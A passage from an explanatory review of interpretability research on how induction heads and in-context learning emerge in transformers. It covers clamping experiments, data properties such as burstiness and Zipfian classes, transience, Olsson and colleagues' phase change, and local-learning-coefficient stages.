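| Steps 1 and 2 | Routing, step 4 and step 5 | Much sharper phase change, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Steps 1, 2 and 4, with the routing of queries and keys | Short plateau, then a phase change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
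| Steps 1 and 2, and copying | Step 4, with the routing of queries and keys | Closer to a smooth exponential |
| All of matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

(The "iterations" are probably training sequences, the unit in which an appendix gives the length of the runs. With 32 sequences per batch, 200,000 sequences would be 6,250 updates of the weights. This doesn't affect the comparison between runs.)

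Supplying step 1 only requires fixing one first-layer head to attend one position back. Supplying the whole first layer takes two passes through the model. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the second layer first receives A A 0 B A, where each label's position holds the image that came before it. The second layer uses this version to decide where to attend, then applies the same attention to the original sequence to retrieve a label. This makes routing somewhat easier than usual, because a real residual stream adds the current and previous tokens together.

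Singh and colleagues supplied matching by setting the second-layer head's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 elsewhere. They supplied copying by using the head's attention scores for the two labels as those labels' output logits and setting every other label's logit to minus one billion.

### Why the circuit has three parts

Singh and colleagues use a criterion from the product model, in which a factor improves smoothly only when it is learned on its own. Copying improved smoothly in the transformer, so they count it as one part. When they supplied copying, the remaining steps still produced a short plateau, so these steps had to contain at least two parts. Supplying the first layer as well made the curve closer to exponential, which separates the first layer from the matching of queries and keys in the second layer (hereafter "matching").

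A perfect previous-token attention pattern made little difference by itself. The model still had to write the previous token into the residual stream and learn to read it in the next layer.

The evidence is strongest for copying, which earlier researchers had often assumed to be easy. It is weaker for the first layer, because none of these runs left only the first layer to learn. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) came closer to this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using 12,800 classes and labels that changed from sequence to sequence. Ordinary training got stuck on a long plateau. When they fixed the second layer and the output weights at values from a model trained on related data, the model learned quickly, although it still had to learn its first layer. But they supplied matching and copying together, so the result doesn't show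 which of the two had been slowing training.

The first layer also contributes to more than one part of the circuit. In the original model, three of the eight first-layer heads were previous-token heads. The other five helped with copying by changing the values that the second layer read. When Singh and colleagues deleted those five heads but preserved the second layer's attention, accuracy fell to 34%. When they preserved the values instead, accuracy stayed at 99%. This probably explains why forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token made learning much slower, even though forcing one or several of them did little harm.

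Another experiment set how one second-layer head divided its attention between the correct and wrong labels, while the other heads could still learn. With all attention on the correct label, the loss fell exponentially. As the attention became more evenly divided, learning slowed, and at an equal split the usual phase change returned. With all attention on the wrong label, learning was smooth again, because the model copied both labels from the context and subtracted the wrong one. A head with a strongly negative induction score can therefore contribute to the right answer, although this solution worked less well on new label pairs when the head's attention was imperfect.

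### More classes slow matching and more labels slow copying

Increasing either the number of classes or the number of labels delayed the phase change. To find out why, Singh and colleagues trained matching and copying separately, supplying the other two parts of the circuit each time. More classes slowed only matching, and more labels slowed only copying. When they supplied only the first layer, increasing either number slowed learning, so that experiment alone could not have shown which part each increase affected.

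They suggest that a larger set requires more precise matching or copying. The number of examples of each label may matter too. Each label is the correct answer in 20% of sequences when there are five labels, but in less than 7% when there are 15. If the model has to learn to output every label separately, it gets fewer useful examples of each.

The clamps themselves partly cause the clean separation. When a clamp supplies copying, the model never has to choose among labels that are absent from the context, so adding more of them hardly changes its task. When a clamp supplies matching, the model already attends to the correct label, so the number of images it would otherwise have to distinguish matters little. The experiment still shows how strongly each part responds to the property that does affect it. The main results held for five different sets of initial weights, with some variation.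 In some ordinary runs, training with 15 labels took no longer than training with 10.

### Why several heads learn the same thing

All eight second-layer heads learned some induction, although the strongest was nearly sufficient on its own. The trained model was right about 98% of the time with only that head active, and also about 98% of the time with only that head deleted. Deleting any other single head had almost no effect.

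Singh and colleagues activated heads one at a time, and several did well on their own. Adding heads in order of strength reduced the loss at every step. The heads contribute additively, so each can partly compensate when another is deleted. Someone who only deleted heads one at a time might therefore wrongly conclude that most of them do nothing.

The model didn't need several heads to learn the task either, though extra heads sped up learning. When Singh and colleagues disabled seven of the eight second-layer heads throughout training, the model still reached nearly perfect accuracy, whichever head remained. The phase change came later than with all eight heads. Training with the strongest head and any one other was almost as fast as training with all eight.

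The head that learned fastest when trained alone also became the strongest in the full model. The strength ranking of the other heads was less predictable. The second-strongest head was the third slowest when trained alone, which suggests that one induction head affects how quickly others form.

Singh and colleagues found mixed evidence that later heads specialise in correcting the first head's mistakes. The strongest head alone failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences, and the other heads also did worse than usual on those, so the sequences may simply have been harder. However, two later heads made almost no errors copying the two labels that the strongest head copied relatively badly.

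Previous-token heads were redundant too. Each of the three supported at least one of the strongest induction heads, and some induction heads could use more than one of them. Heads in larger models can duplicate one another similarly. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) trained transformers on associative recall, where the model must retrieve the value that appeared with a given key. The first step of the circuit formed only in layer 3 and the second only in layer 4, and all heads in the same layer attended similarly to the relevant tokens.

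### Is copying the hardest part?

Different studies appear to disagree about this, partly because they measure different things:

| Study | What it measures | Copying | Rest of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | Order of learning on text-like sequences | Early | Both key matrices later |
| Muşat and colleagues | Time to emerge with $N$ pairs in the context | First, in time proportional to $N$ | Matching, then the previous-token head, in time proportional to $N^2$ |
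| Reddy | Order of learning in a three-number model | First and slowly | Attention in both layers, abruptly |
| Singh and colleagues | Learning of each part when the others are supplied | Slower with more labels | Matching slower with more classes |

The order in which the parts emerge depends on which one gets a useful gradient first, and this favours copying. That order is separate from a part's speed in isolation, which is how fast it improves when everything else already works, and from its sensitivity to data, which is how much longer it takes to learn when the task changes. Copying can therefore emerge first and still take longer to learn than matching when there are enough labels.

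Reddy's model shows that the first part to emerge can also account for most of the delay. He reduced the circuit to one number for each attention layer and a third, $\xi$, for how well the output weights line up with the labels. When all three are zero, only $\xi$ has a gradient, and the loss falls with $\xi$ at the rate

$$\frac{L-N}{L\,(2N+1)},$$

where $L$ is the number of possible labels and $N$ the number in each context. For 32 labels and eight pairs this is 0.044. It is zero if every context contains all the labels, because predicting labels from the context then gives no advantage. As $\xi$ slowly grows, it strengthens the gradients for attention, which the model then learns abruptly.

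In this formula, more labels make it easier to start learning to copy, while Singh and colleagues found that more labels made copying slower to learn. The two results are compatible because Reddy's $\xi$ treats all labels alike, so his model leaves out the extra training needed to learn each one separately. A larger label set can make copying from the context more useful while also giving the model more to learn.

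The theory of Muşat and colleagues also leaves out this effect, because it uses one number to control copying for all labels. Singh and colleagues always used two pairs per context, so they could not have seen that matching and the first layer are learned more slowly in longer contexts. Each study held constant a factor that, if varied, might have made a different part of the circuit the bottleneck.

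The clamping experiments don't show which part is hardest to learn with 50 classes and five labels. Supplying copying shortened the phase change to 50,000 iterations and supplying the first layer shortened it to 75,000, but both clamps also helped in other ways. The copying clamp excluded the three absent labels from the start, and the first-layer clamp made routing easier. The progress measures don't rank the parts either, because they showed copying emerging sooner than a larger group of steps that included copying.

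Some evidence from the same model points away from copying. At the 50% plateau, the model already predicted the right two labels, so it must have learned some copying before the phase change. First-layer heads were still contributing directly to the output at that stage, so the future induction heads may not have done all of this copying. In the finished model, giving the strongest head perfect attention reduced its errors from 1,553 to 58, so nearly all of its errors came from attending to the wrong place. Several of the weaker heads, however, copied badly even with perfect attention.

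### What this could mean for large vocabularies

Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, since a model has to be able to copy any token in its vocabulary, which often contains tens of thousands. Designers usually prefer large vocabularies because they encode the same text in fewer tokens. Singh and colleagues base this conjecture on a task with five labels by default, and their paper contains no experiments on language.

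The 2025 experiment with 12,800 classes is closer in scale. Each class in the original data had its own label, so there were apparently just as many labels, and ordinary training did get stuck. But the number of classes had also grown, so harder matching could have caused the delay.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, also expect vocabulary size to affect when induction heads appear, citing Singh and colleagues and *The emergence of sparse attention*. Their main experiments don't test this. They used vocabularies of 50,257 tokens for natural text and 10,000 for artificial sequences, and for the artificial sequences they examined only whether induction heads formed, not when.

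A direct test on natural text would be difficult because changing the vocabulary also changes how the text is split into tokens. Aoyama and colleagues point out that splitting words into fragments creates more repeated token pairs, which induction heads learn from. A larger vocabulary keeps more words whole, so it could delay induction heads by reducing repetition, even if copying were no harder. Artificial sequences would avoid this problem because an experimenter could enlarge the vocabulary while keeping the repetition rate and context length the same.

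## How training data decide between induction and other solutions

Suppose every training sequence contains a token A followed by a token B, and ends with another A. An induction head predicts B by finding the earlier A. If the pair always appears in the same position, a model can instead use a positional shortcut, copying from that position without comparing tokens. If A is followed by the same B in every sequence, the model can memorise the pair and ignore the earlier context. When both conditions hold, all three solutions fit the training data perfectly. Their predictions differ only on unfamiliar sequences, where the pair has moved or A has a new partner.

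Most of the experiments described so far drew new labels or a new transition matrix for every sequence, which ruled out solutions other than induction. The exception was training on a fixed set of Markov chains, where models memorised small sets and learned induction from large ones. When several solutions fit the data, other properties of the data influence which one the model learns, how soon it learns it and whether it keeps it.

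### Bursty sequences and rare classes

Language models learn from context even though nobody trains them specifically to do so. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) suspected that the statistics of text were partly responsible. Text is bursty, meaning that a word that is rare overall tends to occur several times in the same passage.

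They tested this with images of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labelled images, followed by a ninth image (the query) for a 12-layer transformer to label. Every character class kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it. In bursty sequences, three of the eight context images came from the query's class and three from a second class, so that the model couldn't find the answer by choosing the most frequent label. In the remaining sequences the classes were random, and the context rarely helped.

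One test measured in-context learning with new characters, which were randomly labelled 0 or 1 in each sequence. Another measured in-weights learning with familiar characters and labels, but without the query's class in the context. A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and worsened in-weights learning. Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 and then 12,800 did the same, since each class then appeared less often. In-context learning also improved when each class had several possible labels, or when the images of a class varied more. The effect of image variation surprised Chan and colleagues because variation also makes images harder to match, but it evidently hampered memorisation more.

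When all classes were equally common, the models learned to use either the context or information stored in their weights, but not both. Word frequencies in natural text roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the probability of the item of rank $r$ is proportional to $1/r^\alpha$. If $\alpha = 1$ and there are 12,800 classes, the ten most common make up about 29% of all examples, while most of the others are very rare. A model trained on this distribution memorised the common classes and still used the context for new ones. Less skew reduced memorisation, and more skew reduced in-context learning. Natural languages also have an $\alpha$ near 1, but Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on how the model is trained.

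The same data produced no in-context learning in two older types of recurrent network. That 2022 result doesn't extend to all later alternatives to the transformer, since Mamba has learned to estimate random Markov chains from context. The experiments also measured only behaviour. A model that passes the first test must be using the context, but it may not be using an induction head to do so.

### How varied distances defeat a positional shortcut

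Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, analyse a task in which induction competes with a positional shortcut. Each training sequence has $\ell$ irrelevant tokens, a trigger token, an output token, another $\ell$ irrelevant tokens and the trigger again. The model has to predict the output token. For $\ell = 3$, the sequence has this form:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
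|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | – | – | – | trigger | output | – | – | – | trigger |
| Test | – | trigger | output | – | – | – | – | – | trigger |

In training, the answer is always at the midpoint, position $(T+1)/2$, where $T = 2\ell+3$ is the position of the final trigger. The test sequences have unequal gaps, so a model that attends to the midpoint copies an irrelevant token.

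The theorem covers one attention layer. The input vector at each position already contains the preceding token, which a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. All weights start at zero. Training consists of one large gradient step on the value matrix, which learns to copy, and then one on the combined query and key matrix, which learns where to attend.

With a single $\ell$ and a single trigger, the second step stores two main associations. One links position $T$ to the midpoint and the position after it. The other links the current token to any position preceded by the same token, which is the matching rule of an induction head. Both associations have strength proportional to $1/T$.

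When $\ell$ varies, each value strengthens a different positional link, but all values strengthen the same induction rule. Having more triggers weakens induction, because the model must learn a separate match for each one. If a sequence has gap $\ell$ with probability $q_\ell$ and there are $N_{\text{trg}}$ triggers, the strengths are roughly proportional to

$$\text{strongest shortcut: } \max_\ell \frac{q_\ell}{\ell}, \qquad \text{induction: } \frac{1}{N_{\text{trg}}}\sum_\ell \frac{q_\ell}{\ell} .$$

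Kawata and colleagues call the maximum divided by the sum the max-sum ratio. They prove that this ratio has two thresholds, both of order $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. Below the lower threshold, the model answers correctly for every pair of gaps that fits within the maximum length. Above the upper one, it fails on some sequences. The theorem assumes suitable learning rates and far fewer triggers than tokens in the vocabulary. A version for finite data has thresholds of the same order, but one of its two sample requirements grows with the fifth power of the vocabulary size.

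The ratio is 1 if all sequences have the same gap, 0.27 if gaps from 3 to 8 are equally common, and 0.20 if gaps from 10 to 15 are. Longer gaps help because short sequences produce the strongest positional links. With 10 triggers and a threshold of exactly 1/10, a uniform range starting at $\ell = 1$ would have to extend to about 12,400, but one starting at 10 would only have to reach 26.

Longer sequences require more computation, however. If computation grows with $\ell^2$ and the ratio must not exceed $1/N_{\text{trg}}$, the mixture that requires the least computation uses gaps from 1 to $N_{\text{trg}}$ with probabilities proportional to their length. For four triggers, gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

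In experiments with the one-layer model, a wider range of gaps improved accuracy on unequal gaps, and more triggers required a wider range. Many wrong answers came from the midpoint or from the answer's position in the shortest training sequences. A three-layer transformer with feed-forward layers, with all its weights trained together, made a similar but more gradual transition.

Kawata and colleagues leave the interaction between two layers to future work. This interaction could matter a great deal, because a positional shortcut needs only one layer and could form before the previous-token head that an induction head depends on. Their proof also gives every absolute position its own code, so models that encode the distance between tokens might learn different shortcuts.

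### Sequence length, vocabulary size and repetition

Even when induction is the right solution, the data affect how long it takes to appear. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues explain part of the delay with a model that must find one relevant position among $T$. Each position holds a random vector of dimension $d$, and the target is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The model learns one attention score per position and a matrix for the linear function.

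Its training reduces to two numbers, both initially zero. One, $w$, measures how far the matrix has aligned with the correct function, and the other, $\Delta a$, is the score advantage of the relevant position. Near the start,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{1+\Delta a}{T\sqrt d}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} \approx \frac{w}{T\sqrt d} .$$

As in the theory of Muşat and colleagues, uniform attention dilutes the signal, so the matrix aligns slowly, and attention gets no useful gradient until the matrix has begun to align. After that, attention and the matrix speed up each other's learning. The plateau lasts for a time of order $T\sqrt d\,\log(T\sqrt d)$. With $d = 64$, doubling the sequence length from 512 to 1,024 makes the plateau about 2.2 times as long.

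Repetition shortens the plateau in two ways. If the relevant vector appears $B$ times in the context, uniform attention gives it $B$ times the weight, and the plateau becomes about $B$ times shorter. The repetition can also occur across the data, with the same vector filling the relevant position in a share $p$ of all sequences. The model quickly learns the correct output for that vector, which is enough to attract attention to the right position, and the remaining directions then become easier to learn. This changes the plateau length to the order of

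$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}} .$$

For $d = 64$, a share of 10% shortens the plateau by about 17%, and a share of 50% by about 75%. Length, dimension and repetition had effects in the same directions in a standard two-layer transformer trained with Adam, but at different rates.

Zucchet and colleagues then turned to associative recall, the task of looking up a key's value, which requires an induction circuit. The time to reach 5% accuracy closely followed

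$$0.55\; N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\; N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25},$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the vocabulary size and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ the number of key-value pairs in the context. Doubling the number of pairs therefore delays induction by a factor of about 4.8, and doubling the vocabulary delays it by 1.7. The exponent for pairs is close to the quadratic law that Muşat and colleagues derived for a similar task. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that it is so high because both attention layers have to learn a sparse pattern together. The two patterns did form at the same time, in a single phase change.

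The vocabulary result gives some support to the conjecture that large vocabularies delay induction heads, though harder matching could again be the cause.

Repeating the relevant key within the context made induction appear up to four times sooner. Drawing the query more often from two favoured tokens made it appear up to twice as soon. Both figures come from tests without repetition. But too much repetition in training led to solutions that failed these tests. For example, if a key and its value occur twice, the model may be able to choose the most frequent value without matching the query to a key. Chan and colleagues had blocked this shortcut by including a second class three times.

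### In-context learning that later disappears

Chan and colleagues trained their models for about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained similar models for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences, so the context always contained the answer. Accuracy on the in-context test peaked and then declined while the training loss kept falling, a pattern they call transience. Gibson and colleagues likewise saw memorisation replace an induction circuit in models trained on finite sets of Markov chains.

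Making the model deeper had no consistent effect. Using more classes slowed the decline of in-context learning, as did drawing the classes from a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1. An exponent of 2 prevented in-context learning from appearing. A moderate penalty on large weights stopped the decline for as long as the experiments lasted. Penalising only the feed-forward layers or the image encoder also helped, but penalising only attention did not. This fits the idea that in-context learning is displaced by associations stored mainly outside the attention layers.

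A smaller model showed that the replacement need not be pure memorisation. In 2025, Singh and colleagues reproduced transience in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers, using 12,800 classes and two labelled images per context. They used four tests to distinguish the possible strategies. In the examples below, the query is an image of class X, which had label 24 throughout training:

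| Test | Example context | What the answer shows | Result late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | X 0, Y 1 | 0 requires the context | In-context learning fades |
| In-weights | Y 25, Z 26 | 24 requires memory alone | Little or no success |
| Hybrid | Y 24, Z 26 | 24 requires memory, but the label is present | 98.7% correct |
| Flipped | X 25, Y 24 | 25 indicates in-context learning, 24 the hybrid | 24 |

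From the labels in the context, the final model selected the one that its weights associated with the query, regardless of which image came before that label. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. It coexisted with in-context learning from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences and gradually became dominant.

### How the two strategies help and compete with each other

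Both strategies use the same second-layer heads to copy a label to the output. The first-layer heads attend to the previous token in in-context learning, but to their own position in the hybrid strategy. Singh and colleagues think these self-attending heads turn each label into a typical representation of its class, which the second layer can compare with the query, but the researchers could not verify this directly.

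They confirmed the division between the layers by combining weights from different stages of the same run. Replacing the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the final one hardly changed their behaviour, except in checkpoints from the initial plateau. Fixing the first layer at one checkpoint preserved the strategy from that point, even with later versions of the second layer.

Learning either strategy also helps the model learn the other. In-context learning appeared quickly when the data also allowed the hybrid strategy, but was delayed in the earlier clamping experiment with 12,800 classes, where changing labels ruled the hybrid out. Using the finished second layer of a model that had ended up with the hybrid removed that delay, but this layer had earlier served in-context learning and might have kept something useful from that stage. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another model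 on data that only the hybrid could solve. Its second layer also made in-context learning possible, but only if they took it after the model had seen between about 10 million and 32 million sequences. Before that, the layer had probably learned too little, and afterwards it may have become too specialised.

To test for competition, they took checkpoints from the hybrid-only run and continued training on ordinary bursty data. Early checkpoints developed in-context learning for a while, but late ones never did. Once the model has fully learned the hybrid strategy, little error remains for in-context learning to correct, as with memorised pairs in the theory of Musat and colleagues. In-context learning also needs the first-layer heads to attend to different positions than the hybrid strategy does.

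Singh and colleagues capture both effects by extending the product model of plateaus. With single numbers in place of vectors and targets of 1, their loss is

$$L = \big[(1-abc)^2 + \mu\big]\,(1-dbc)^2 + \alpha\, a^2 d^2 .$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are the shared second-layer parts, $a$ is the first layer's contribution to in-context learning, and $d$ is its contribution to the hybrid. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$. The loss is $\mu$ when $a = b = c = 1$ and $d = 0$, and zero when $d = b = c = 1$ and $a = 0$. The full model uses a longer vector for $d$, which makes $d$ slower to learn. In simulations, $a$ grew first and helped to train $b$ and $c$, then returned to zero as $d$ replaced it. With $\mu = 0$, both solutions reach zero loss, and the one that is learned faster stays.

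In the transformer, $\mu$ could reflect the difficulty of matching two different drawings of the same character, which only in-context learning has to do. Singh and colleagues removed this difficulty by putting the exact query image in the context, and in-context learning persisted. The same change prevented any visible decline in a 12-layer transformer, although in-context learning had only partly faded in the comparison run by the end of training. The result supports the model with $\mu$, but identical images may also speed up in-context learning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of in-context learning's final disadvantage.

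*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains transience differently for models trained on a finite set of tasks. It finds that the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one. A model that has only partly fitted the memorising solution therefore generalises to new tasks, and loses this ability as the fit improves. On this view, transience is a form of underfitting and doesn't require two competing mechanisms. In both explanations, in-context learning lies near the path to a solution that relies on memory. In the two-layer image model, at least, the weight-swapping experiments show that a specific part of the network changes its role during training.

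### Inferring a task instead of copying an answer

Induction heads can answer only if the context contains the answer. But people also give language models examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, and then ask about a country that is not in the examples. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studies a small version of this problem. Each of three tasks labels the same 64 classes of items differently. The context shows four items with their labels from one task, and the query is an item from a class not shown in the context. The model has to work out which task applies and recall the query's label for that task.

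A two-layer transformer with one head per layer and a feed-forward classifier learned this in three phases:

| Accuracy | First layer attends to | Second layer attends to | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | The query | The query | The query alone |
| About 75% | The labels in the context | The query | The query and the set of labels |
| 100% | The item before each label | The labels in the context | The query and the complete pairs |

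In the first phase, the model can do little better than choose among three possible labels. In the last phase, it uses the same first-layer pattern as an induction circuit, but its second layer combines the labelled examples to identify the task.

The middle phase is less obvious, because the model doesn't yet know which label belongs to which item. Minegishi and colleagues explain it with a simpler case that has two tasks and $K$ classes, each with its own label. The query then has two possible labels. If one of them appears in the context, it belongs to another item and cannot be the answer. This happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, so the accuracy is

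$$\frac12 + \frac{2}{K-1},$$

or 79% for 8 classes and 56% for 32. Models restricted to the middle circuit matched the formula almost exactly. Elimination explains less of the main experiment, where 64 classes shared 32 labels. If each class drew its label independently, some labels would be common in one task and absent from another. By a rough estimate, four labels would then identify the task about three times in four.

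Shuffling the labels among the context items does not affect this circuit, and accuracy on shuffled contexts rose when the circuit formed. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that similar circuits could explain why random labels in the examples harm language models' performance surprisingly little.

With one task there was a single phase, as in ordinary induction experiments. With 128 or 256 classes, the model went straight from the first phase to the last, as the formula suggests, because knowing the set of labels helps very little with so many classes. Greater variation within classes could also remove the early phases by making the items harder to memorise.

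A model with two heads per layer improved much more smoothly. One head used only the query, while the other came to use the complete examples. The second head's attention still went through a stage like the middle phase at around 30,000 steps, but with no corresponding jump in accuracy.

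## Induction heads in the training of language models

Induction heads form early in the training of language models, often within a short window, even though induction is only one of many kinds of prediction useful for ordinary text. Most of the evidence comes from checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. Researchers measure the attention heads in each checkpoint and compare the results with that checkpoint's predictions.

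### The phase change found in 2022

Olsson and colleagues founded this line of work with a study of 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers, with or without feed-forward layers. The researchers trained them on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 checkpoints of each. The six "full-scale" models had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers saved only about 15 checkpoints of each of these, at intervals that doubled as training went on.

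The study's in-context learning score measures how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 nats at first, then rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as it does early on. In the small models the rise came somewhat sooner, at 1 to 3 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window, except in one-layer models, which formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

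The loss also fell more steeply for a while, leaving a small bump in its curve. A bump visible in the average loss means that the model's predictions changed widely. Olsson and colleagues looked at individual tokens in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel and found that most of the changes involved repeated text. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name. It became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", as an induction head would, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

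After the window, the score was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score subtracts this out. A model can also develop new mechanisms while its score stays constant. As it improves at the 50th token, it has to find harder regularities to keep its loss at the 500th token 0.4 nats lower than at the 50th.

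### Causal evidence in small models, correlations in large ones

To test whether induction heads produce in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues deleted heads one at a time and measured the score again. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The result is harder to interpret in models with feed-forward layers, because deleting a head also disrupts whatever those layers compute from its output. They did not run deletion experiments on the full-scale models.

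*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that such a deletion in a finished model shows only what the model needs at that checkpoint. It distinguishes this from the stronger claim that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop, which calls for an experiment that changes when the circuit can form.

Olsson and colleagues ran one such experiment, with "smeared keys". Each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before it:

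$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1} .$$

The model learns $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ converts it into a number between 0 and 1. If A B occurred earlier, the key at B's position now also contains the key of A, so a later A can find B without a previous-token head. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it sooner than usual. (The convolution that let one-layer models learn random Markov chains works in a similar way.)

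This result counts against one alternative explanation, that models suddenly learn to combine their layers and induction is only one of many benefits. A one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with the first, yet its in-context learning still improved. But smearing gives every head access to pairs of neighbouring tokens, so it may also help heads that do something other than induction.

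Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence by type of model:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The correlation in the full-scale models is weaker than it appears from the curves. In four of the six, the checkpoints nearest the change came at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one fell inside the window. Two abilities that formed a billion tokens apart could therefore appear to form together. Models trained on the same dataset also saw the same examples in the same order, which could make their timing more alike. However, small models trained on a different dataset showed the same change.

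Later work has narrowed the claim about large models. In-context learning often means few-shot learning, in which the model continues a prompt containing several examples of a task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples illustrate. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, deleting function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than deleting induction heads did. Some heads scored highly both as induction heads and as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the strongest function-vector heads in place, deleting induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy only about as much as deleting random heads did.

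On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, deleting either kind of head had no clear effect beyond that of deleting random heads, which doesn't fit well with the 2022 results for small models with feed-forward layers. The phase change therefore remains good evidence about how models come to benefit from longer text, but it is much weaker evidence about how they learn a task from examples.

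### Stages in a two-layer language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed a smaller model more closely. It had two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and about 3 million parameters, and it learned from part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They divided its training into five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
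|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns which token usually follows the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | No significant change found |

The bigrams learned in the first stage are fixed statistics of the training text, like the global bigrams that Bietti and colleagues described. They differ from the in-context bigram solution that follows the unigram stage on random Markov chains.

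In this model the previous-token heads formed before the induction heads, whereas in the theory of Muşat and colleagues the previous-token head emerges last. The difference probably comes from the data. In text, the preceding token helps predict common phrases even without induction, and attention to it had already begun to rise in LM2. A previous-token head can therefore receive a useful gradient before the second layer can match anything. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, the head has no use apart from induction.

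The circuit also started to form before its effects were visible. During LM2, the heads that later made up the circuit began to write to and read from the same directions of the residual stream, but their induction attention patterns did not appear until LM4.

### What the local learning coefficient measures

Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries between stages without looking at the heads. They used the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. Suppose a model is at a local minimum, and we accept any nearby weights that raise the loss by at most $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of acceptable weights shrinks roughly as

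$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

For a model with two weights and the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the weights with loss at most $\epsilon$ fill a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$, the second weight can take any value, so the acceptable region is a strip of width $2\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. For the flatter loss $w_1^4$, $\lambda = 1/4$. $\lambda$ therefore works as a measure of complexity that ignores weights the model doesn't use. Each time we halve the permitted rise in the loss, we need $\lambda$ more bits to specify the weights.

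Nobody can compute this volume directly for millions of weights, so Hoogland and colleagues sampled weights close to the current ones and averaged how much the loss rose. The definition requires a local minimum, which a model has usually not reached during training. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trust the ranking of such estimates more than their exact values.

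The stage boundaries are points where the coefficient briefly levels off. The reason for choosing them comes from Bayesian statistics. With $n$ training examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

$$nL + \lambda \log n ,$$

where $L$ is the loss. If a more complex solution lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises $\lambda$ by 10, it becomes the better choice at about 9,100 examples, and the learner switches abruptly. Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so this is only an analogy. Hoogland and colleagues support it by showing that the stages coincide with changes in what the model does.

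The LM3 stage doesn't fit the analogy, because the coefficient fell while previous-token heads were forming, meaning the model became simpler by this measure. The usual theories of learning in stages predict a rise at each step. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible, but they don't have a full explanation. Training with other random seeds produced similar stages, though the researchers don't claim that all transformers develop this way.

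Wang and colleagues measured the coefficient for single heads by varying one head's weights and keeping the rest fixed. The heads' curves were similar at first and then separated, and sorting them by shape alone grouped the heads by function. Induction heads ended with lower values than heads that had memorised many common token combinations, which makes sense because a copying rule takes less information to specify than a list of phrases. The model's two induction heads had almost equal values on general text, but one had a higher value than the other on computer code. Deleting that head most harmed predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

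### When induction appears in three larger models

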